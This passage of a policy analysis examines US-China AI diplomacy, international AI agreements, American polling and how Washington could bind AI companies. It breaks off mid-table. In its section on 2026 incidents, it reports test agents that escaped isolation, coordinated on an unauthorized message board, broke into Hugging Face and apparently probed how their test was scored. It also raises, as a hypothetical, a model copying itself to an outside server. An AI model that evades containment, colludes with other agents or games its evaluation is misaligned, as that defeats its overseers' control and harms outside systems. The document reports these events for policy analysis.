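Each government described the channel in one sentence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The sentences also leave open which agencies would staff it, whether anyone would answer at night, and how soon after an incident a warning must follow. Neither sentence gives AI companies a role, although a company would usually be the first to know about an incident.

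American and Soviet diplomats filled such gaps over many years. The 1963 hotline only carried messages. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained event that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanent offices in both capitals, which were staffed around the clock and later handled the notifications that arms treaties required. The events that require notice would be harder to define for an AI channel. A nuclear detonation is obvious, but a model that has copied itself to an outside server might look like an ordinary software fault for days.

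A channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line, but the Pentagon said China declined. The two militaries have since promised to improve their communications. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page statement as light on details. Analysts quoted in the article still thought it significant that lower-level officials, not only the two presidents, would keep working together.

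### What each side fears

Experts in the United States and China worry that small groups might use AI to carry out attacks. A document from Tsinghua CISS warns that individuals could gain biological capabilities that once required an advanced state laboratory, and argues that this would benefit neither country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommends that the two governments discuss only extreme risks, because neither can contain such misuse alone. The talks would begin with how to test models, since tests in both countries are immature and new abilities can emerge after a model's release. A group of American and Chinese experts on the digital economy agreed in October 2025 that AI poses systemic risks no country can manage alone, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026).

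This fear resembles the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which led Washington and Moscow to cooperate to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. It could give the two governments reason to set joint testing standards or share warnings about terrorists. It would not by itself persuade either government to slow its own laboratories, because each might think it could keep its best models out of the wrong hands.

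A second overlap concerns accidents between the two states. Tsinghua CISS argues that deep mistrust could lead a government to mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. In his November speech, Bessent similarly said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". An incident channel addresses this danger, which may be why it was the easiest thing to agree on.

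The two governments' fears about losing human control are harder to compare. Xi has raised the issue at two summits, and Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". But the same words can describe an AI that resists its operators, a weapon that fires without orders or officials who rely too much on a computer's advice. Only the first would be a reason to stop building more capable systems. Neither leader has said publicly what level of capability he would consider too dangerous. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, doubt about where the danger began made cooperation collapse.

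Each government also fears the other. Trump has repeatedly said that the country leading in AI "wins" and that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). American officials accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

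Chinese officials describe American policy as containment and accuse Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly. Wang said in September that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, has called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation while warning against an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States was interested in talks because it feared losing the race. They also predicted even tighter controls, according to Asia Times (2026), and the chip restrictions in November proved them right.

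The Chinese and American governments usually speak in general terms about dangers that would require them to limit their own AI, but are much more specific about what the other side should stop doing. This pattern is consistent enough to matter, even though Chinese state media are a poor guide to private opinion in the government and American officials speak partly to voters, whose views differ from the president's.

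### Whether the 2026 incidents created a common fear

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

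This attack was closer than Mythos to the danger that both countries claim to share, because no government had ordered it. A Chinese commentary from Tsinghua CISS cites the incident as evidence that sustained communication has become more vital. The commentary also calls it regrettable that Beijing has not set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, leaving Americans to propose most of the topics, and warns that strategic competition could overshadow the talks.

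The break-in can explain at most part of the diplomacy, because the leaders had agreed on a dialogue in May, two months before it happened, and officials were already discussing an emergency channel then. The incident may have helped turn that idea into an announcement in September. Mythos is more likely to have started the diplomacy, since officials gave it as the reason. But a summit was already scheduled, and governments look for things to announce at summits.

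Mythos also frightened the two governments, but they could still disagree about who should stop. An American company had built a model that was unusually good at finding ways into other people's computers. Officials in Beijing could see it as a new American weapon, while officials in Washington could see it as evidence that the United States had to stay ahead. Such disagreement was less likely over the ozone hole, because the gas did the same damage whoever had made it.

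Governments' later actions suggest that the incidents changed what they discussed more than how they saw the race. In the four months after the break-in, Trump twice publicly rejected new rules, and his administration further restricted chips. China kept calling for coordination but announced no limit on its own developers as part of any deal with Washington. The case that the two governments share a fear would be stronger if either had offered a concession.

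That might still change after a worse accident. Fear of nuclear war also took years to produce the INF Treaty. A dangerous AI incident that began in one country and hurt the other might persuade both that they faced the same problem, or it might equally persuade the country that was hurt that the other had attacked it.

### Whether restraint is already rational

If self-interest already favors restraint, as *The Manhattan Trap* and Martin and Kelly argue, diplomats mainly have to help each government see its own interest and trust the other to see it too. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi needed only to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries.

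The argument turns on how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is. Let c be a government's estimate of the chance that it would lose control of AI if it raced alone. Suppose that winning the race is worth 5, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, that losing control is worth −5, and that mutual restraint is worth 3. Racing alone is then worth

5(1 − c) − 5c = 5 − 10c.

If its rival holds back, the government prefers restraint only when c, the risk of catastrophe, is above 20%. If it rates the catastrophe at −45, it prefers restraint when the risk is above 4%. A government can therefore take the danger seriously and still want to race.

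One unconvinced government is also enough to start a race. Suppose both use the first set of values, but Beijing puts the risk at 30% and Washington puts it at 5%. Racing alone is worth 2 to Beijing and 4.5 to Washington, so Washington races whether or not Beijing holds back. With the other payoffs unchanged, Beijing then gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too. The two governments' roles could just as easily be reversed.

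Nobody outside the US and Chinese governments knows how high each puts the risk of losing control of AI, and their public statements are weaker evidence than they seem. Trump's remark that the leader "wins" suggests he thinks the risk is fairly low. Xi's calls for coordination suggest more concern, but a country that is behind also has reason to favor restraint because it gains if the leader slows down.

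Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of what governments fear. The United States has given up chip sales in China, a large market, to hold China back. According to Bessent, China has ordered few Nvidia H200s, the best chip it may buy with an American license, while it tries to build its own supply. Both governments have made real sacrifices to compete but almost none to restrain themselves. Their conduct so far fits the view that each sees the other as the main threat better than the view that both already prefer restraint.

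American chip controls make restraint on AI feel safer to Washington but look like a trap to Beijing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower AI development. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also that the United States should keep its chip restrictions to slow China down. In his view, the American lead would make it safe to take more time. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook.

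Rival governments can still reach a deal. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered the other its main threat when they signed the missile agreements of 1972 and 1987. But each had weapons the other wanted to limit, and each could check what the other did. Two governments that fear each other need a treaty with more concessions from each side and more monitoring than two governments that mainly fear a runaway AI.

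Most experts therefore propose small steps. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thinks a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that officials regularly share research on how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models, without treating the exchange as a negotiation. Red lines and limits on releases might follow once the two sides have built some trust, and disputes over export controls would be handled separately. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, likewise told a security forum in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue because of a "growing need" for cooperation.

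This approach is realistic about what either leader would sign today, but it is slow. The Lima statement took more than a year of work and then lost its forum when the American president changed. At that pace of building trust, negotiators could still be discussing test methods when the systems they meant to limit already exist. The approach also leaves out export controls, the subject that most divides the two governments. Separating the topics may protect the talks from a quarrel over chips, but China is unlikely to discuss a limit on training while Washington alone decides how many chips China may buy.

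### The Council of Europe convention

Other governments have made more law on AI, mostly without China. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. China took no part in the negotiations. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan signed later.

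The convention enters into force about three months after it receives five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. By mid-2025, more than a dozen states had signed it, but none had ratified it.

States that ratify must make sure their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks, give people ways to complain and tell them when they are dealing with a machine. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but each state decides for itself.

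The convention's exemptions remove most of what an agreement on frontier AI would need to cover. The convention does not apply to national defense, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company could therefore train a far more capable model in private without being subject to most of the convention's rules. States can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

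Each party names its own independent oversight body and reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, then at regular intervals. The conference can discuss problems and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. This design suits a treaty about rights within each country, where courts, journalists and citizens can hold the government to its promises, but it would do little to reassure a rival government that suspected a secret training run.

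### Autonomous weapons, the Paris Call and the UN proposal

Three initiatives of November 2026 reached further, either in subject or in ambition, but none created a legal duty that month.

| | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Signed in 2024 | Outside | Binds states that ratify, once in force |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Taking part | Taking part | Undecided |
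| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Did not sign | Did not sign | None |
| UN Secretary-General's framework | Opposes global rules | Favors coordination | No text yet |

On November 21, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. Governments did not settle whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so any one government can block the result.

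Compliance with even a binding text would be hard to check. A drone that needs its operator's approval to fire and one that can fire without it can be the same aircraft with different software, and satellites cannot detect the difference. A state could also switch from one to the other when a war began.

The Paris Call, which President Macron of France promoted, deals more directly with frontier AI. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. They promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

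The agreement's most useful feature is that companies signed it. An alert system needs information from the people who run the models, and the US-China channel has no published arrangement for getting it. But each signatory decides for itself when testing is appropriate, and the agreement has no penalty for companies that report late or not at all.

On November 23 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight would fill the largest gap in the existing agreements, which mostly leave governments and companies to judge themselves. In 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess scientific evidence on AI, but the panel cannot inspect a laboratory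 or give orders.

Guterres cannot require anyone to negotiate. China might welcome a UN process, since in 2025 it proposed a world AI organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Four days before Guterres spoke, Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation. The General Assembly could adopt a framework over American objections by a majority vote, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and most of the leading AI developers are American.

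## What the public believes and would support

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast and that companies should have to meet safety standards. President Trump took nearly the opposite position in Shenzhen. These poll answers may be a weaker foundation for a treaty than they look, because polls often blur worry, knowledge, support and willingness to vote on the issue. People can worry about AI while knowing little about it, and they can support a rule when a pollster describes it without caring enough to vote for a candidate who promises it.

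### How worried Americans are

In a late September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower share, half of voters, in another poll that month.

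Answers about human extinction vary much more, because pollsters ask about it in different ways. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports some of the strongest-sounding results. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a poll for the news outlet Politico, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

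| Poll | What respondents considered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | Whether there is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | 63% said yes |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said likely |

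Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" without thinking it likely. The Quinnipiac figure therefore shows that concern is widespread, but not that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe.

Americans' general view of AI is easier to establish. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, which can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in a randomly recruited panel.

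The alarming events of 2026 barely changed these general views. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said so rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest survey came two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Broad questions like these could miss people who were already concerned and became more so.

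52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Voters who mainly fear misuse by people might be satisfied with limits on who can use a model and see no need to limit how capable it is.

### What people know

Pollsters have to keep their questions about AI simple. Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that most people have heard of AI but do not think about it much. Pew avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias", and about a fifth of respondents say they are not sure on some questions. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a 2025 review of the research, finds that awareness is rising but uneven.

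In a poll on a real treaty proposal, few respondents could say whether a cap on training compute was strict or loose, so their answers would depend mostly on how the pollster described the cap. Their views on whether AI should remain under human control are probably firmer, because answering that question takes no technical knowledge.

Knowing more about AI does not seem to make people oppose regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked respondents three factual questions, with the answers face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. Those who got all three right supported regulation more than the others did. But the test measures familiarity with AI in the news, and a high score is weak evidence that someone understands how inspectors would check a data center.

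### Standards, a slowdown or a ban

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that advocates AI regulation, had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results, with a margin of error of 4.2 points:

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
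| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Most of these voters apparently rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. A campaigner could quote the last row to show that voters want a ban, and an AI company could quote the second to show that they do not. The word "temporary" may also have increased support for the ban in the last row. Support for a ban on building a data center locally also depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative was one with safeguards.

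The wording also favored standards. The standards option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, whereas the no-regulation option placed all responsibility on users. But Quinnipiac, which does not campaign on AI, found similar support, with 86% of adults saying they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

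Quinnipiac also gave respondents four options on the pace of AI. Forty-seven percent chose to slow down, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Opposition is higher when polls ask about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters said in October that they opposed companies building it. Those voters may not all want a law against it, and many respondents will have first met the idea in the question. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults on the same subject. Even when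 a sponsor with a cause hires competent pollsters, it chooses which questions to ask and which results to put in the headline.

The polls are therefore solid evidence that the public supports compulsory safety rules and some slowing of AI development. The evidence of support for a halt is much weaker, and supporters of a treaty to stop frontier development would have to win over many people whose first choice was something milder.

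### Who should oversee advanced AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey about who should oversee the most capable AI systems. RAND, an American research organization, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated monitoring such systems at 6 or higher, and 48% gave it a 10. Respondents also cared about competition. 72% gave a 6 or higher to American leadership in AI, and 72% did the same for concern about Chinese leadership. At least half of the sample therefore gave high ratings to both monitoring and concern about China.

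The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" advanced AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who picked an arrangement chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business, rather than the US government or private companies alone.

Sargent and colleagues used a regression to find which attitudes went with each choice, holding age, income, sex and the other attitudes constant. Each extra point on the importance of monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%. Each extra point of concern about China raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14%, so five extra points roughly doubled them. Concern about China had no significant effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Fear of AI therefore went with support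 for international oversight, while fear of China went with support for American control. Many people have both fears, so a campaign for or against a treaty could emphasize either one.

The RAND result is encouraging for a treaty but only indirectly relevant. A multinational partnership that runs AI systems could consist entirely of American allies, which would be very different from having a rival country's inspectors check systems that American companies still ran.

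### If China might cheat, or inspectors came to America

A treaty's opponents would say that China will cheat and that inspectors will steal secrets. None of these surveys reports how hearing either argument affects support. The Politico poll comes closest. Although 63% of its respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind. Quinnipiac's question about standards mentioned a slowdown but not a rival, and 86% accepted the slowdown. The gap suggests that support for restraint is weaker once voters think about losing a race, but the two polls differ in other ways, so it does not measure the effect of mentioning a rival.

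Voters may care less about the AI race with China than politicians assume. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them, as a treaty might require.

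Voters' reaction to inspections on American soil is harder to predict. Inspections might reassure them, since China would have to admit inspectors too, or might seem to them like licensed spying. A useful experiment would describe the same AI pause to everyone and vary only whether American agencies expected to catch Chinese cheating in time and whether foreign inspectors could enter American data centers. The Senate's condition that no chemical samples leave the United States suggests that inspectors' access would matter to legislators, whatever voters thought.

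### Whether distrust lowers support

Many Americans distrust the institutions that might control AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than chose either party. An earlier survey by Zhang and Dafoe (2020), summarized in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), also found only low to moderate trust in governments, companies and international bodies to manage AI. At that time, Americans trusted university researchers and the military most to develop it.

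Distrust does not seem to reduce support for AI regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study of seven countries, neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies predicted whether a person supported it. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult American citizens, and 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities in both parties. People may want rules because they distrust companies, even if they also doubt the officials who would write them.

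Distrust could still weaken support for any particular inspectorate. Sargent and colleagues count "none of the above" as no opinion, but some respondents may have meant they trusted nobody on the list. Voters would also have to believe an inspector who said that China was complying with a treaty, a kind of trust that domestic rules do not require.

### China and other countries

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the fullest comparison across countries, covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied randomly and independently in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote them, and whether they applied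 nationally or internationally. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. These gaps understate how strongly people felt, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same value on a given feature. When the proposals differed, people must have chosen the safety one roughly 60% of the time and the international one about 53%.

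| | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Britain, Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| India, South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |

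The two countries that matter most for an AI treaty were the only two whose citizens did not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in leading AI powers have less to gain from sharing control. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI, where one country's choices most obviously endanger others. However, respondents saw "international" only as one word in a short description and were not told what their own country would have to give up.

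The Chinese answers need particular caution. Foreign researchers usually must use local firms, the authorities restrict sensitive questions, and respondents may suspect they are being watched. Researchers have found markedly lower support for the Communist Party when Chinese citizens can answer indirectly. AI regulation is a less dangerous subject, but agreeing that the national government should handle it is still the safe answer, though not quite the official one, since Beijing publicly promotes international AI governance. The survey firm, Dynata, also recruits through online panels, and its quotas for age, gender and education cannot make up for the absence of people who never join one. This weakness affects all seven countries, but it matters more for the overall level of support than for comparisons between proposals.

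Even an accurate poll would have to be interpreted differently in China, where the leadership does not need voters' support to ratify a treaty. Chinese public opinion could still affect whether the government presented a concession as a victory or hid it.

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in rich countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Poorer countries may expect more from economic growth, which could make them reluctant to join a treaty that slowed it.

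People who worry about AI do not always favor restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Weapons that kill without human control had the least support in every country. But across the six uses, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some people see military AI as a dangerous necessity. If so, a frightened public might demand that its own side stay ahead.

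### How much AI matters to voters

Few Americans choose candidates because of AI. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of registered voters named it as one of their top two issues. Among the 27% who thought extinction from AI likely, roughly one in 14 named AI as a top issue, or about 2% of all voters. People who expected extinction were therefore barely more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

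In the November midterm elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The remaining voters were split among all other issues, including AI. AI came up in some campaigns through data centers, which affect people's neighborhoods and electricity bills. A voter angry about a data center might support a limit on AI computing, but moving the data center to another state would satisfy that voter just as well.

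The public has so far put little pressure on the White House. In September, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but he rejected global rules in November. Even the nuclear freeze movement, with its crowds and organizers, influenced policy only slowly.

### Whether a worried public could keep a treaty alive

Inattentive voters could make a treaty easier to ratify. Their general support for safety rules widens what Putnam calls the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified, because a senator who voted for a moderate agreement would risk little with voters in either party. A president trusted by those who fear China could widen it further, as Reagan did with people who distrusted Moscow. Voters need to trust someone who understands inspection methods, but they do not need to understand the methods themselves. Most supporters of the 1987 missile treaty did not understand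 neutron detectors.

Keeping the treaty would be harder. Voters could not see a disaster that a pause had prevented, while companies could point to medicines and jobs that it had delayed. An ambiguous report of Chinese cheating might also turn people against the treaty if they had never heard how often inspectors raise false alarms. The companies the treaty restrains would be watching closely, but voters who do not rank AI among their main concerns are unlikely to punish a president for leaving it.

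A serious AI disaster could quickly turn a vague worry into a reason to vote. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. But voters might not support a treaty if they blamed China for the disaster.

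## Whether Washington and Beijing could bind their own AI companies

If an American president promised China that US companies would stop training larger models, the companies would not have to obey until a law required it. Officials would also need the power to check that companies complied, and the rule would have to outlast the president who made it. China's leaders can make such a rule more easily, but local officials and companies may evade it, and the leaders may not want to enforce it.

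### Routes to an American commitment

A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so ratification requires support from both. Presidents make most international commitments in other ways, and *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) describes these for Congress.

| Route | Approval | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Often none until Congress passes a further law |
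| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses, as for an ordinary law | Congress can include binding rules in the same law |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Usually only what existing law already lets the president impose |
| Non-binding instrument | The president alone | None of its own |

The second route needs only a majority in each chamber, although senators usually need 60 votes to end debate on a bill. Congress used it to approve the 1972 limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles. A president acting alone could move fastest, but federal law bars him from accepting militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons without a treaty or an act of Congress. A cap that covered military AI might fall under that law.

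Even a Senate-approved treaty may not bind a company. Mulligan explains that many treaties are not "self-executing", meaning they bind the United States toward other countries but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law. After the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress took another 18 months to pass the law implementing it. An AI treaty would probably need a similar law to define offenses, set penalties and let inspectors into private buildings.

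### How easily a president can leave

The Constitution does not mention withdrawal from treaties, and presidents have claimed that power. When President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter had the power to do so. A court avoided the question again after President George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defenses (Nevitt and Patel, 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*). In 2019 Congress required four months' notice before a withdrawal from Open Skies, a treaty on observation flights. The Justice Department argued that the waiting period interfered with the president's exclusive authority.

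Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues that leaving an agreement should require the same approval as joining it, but no court has adopted his rule.

Rejoining a treaty can be almost as easy as leaving it. Nevitt and Patel argue that the Senate's 1992 approval of the UN climate convention still stands, so a future president could rejoin without a new vote, and US membership would resume after 90 days. Rejoining would help less with an AI treaty. If a president suspended a limit on training for four years, the next one could restore it, but the companies would already have more capable models.

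A domestic law is harder to undo. A president who withdrew from an AI treaty could tell officials not to enforce the law implementing it, but only Congress could repeal that law, and companies that broke it would risk penalties under the next administration. Such a law would make an American promise much more believable, but it could also leave American companies under limits after China had stopped observing its own. Congress could write the law to lapse when the agreement ended, but then a president could free the companies just by withdrawing.

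A commitment might have to last more than a decade. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would run from 2029 to 2040, so the commitment would have to survive the US presidential inaugurations of 2033 and 2037. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, it would have a 64% chance of surviving both.

### The order against Anthropic

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw its best models. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

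The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. On June 26 the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a restricted group, and it lifted the order four days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

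Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on export control law. That law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to the person's home country, and it lets officials impose a license requirement on one company by letter. The law fits a model's weights best, but Anthropic's weights had stayed on its own servers, and export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House had passed a bill to cover remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also questions whether the law fits, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented. The dispute ended without a court ruling on whether the law applied.

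The episode is good evidence that Washington can take a model off the market quickly, but weak evidence that it could enforce a limit on development, because export controls apply when technology reaches a foreigner. A company that trained a forbidden model with American staff and kept it in the building might export nothing.

Officials have also relied on pressure. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had vetted. An executive order that June called for a "voluntary framework" for sharing frontier models with the government, and Just Security points out that a compulsory system would have needed authority from Congress. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic made the framework voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government still had not published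 the framework in October. Such pressure may work on companies, but another government could not easily rely on unpublished rules that officials can change informally.

### What the White House Accord leaves voluntary

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

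The White House has since set deadlines, including one of December 31 for the companies to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Those auditors could be useful to a treaty, because a national inspectorate would need people who already know how AI laboratories work. But the Accord is about how companies supervise themselves. A company could pass every audit and keep training larger models, and the Accord sets no penalty for failing one. Around the time of the signing, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

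### The bills in Congress

A law carrying out an AI treaty would have to let officials find out what companies were training, inspect their work, stop it and punish violations. As of early December 2026, three bills would grant some of these powers. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison below draws mainly on Hashim and colleagues.

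| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
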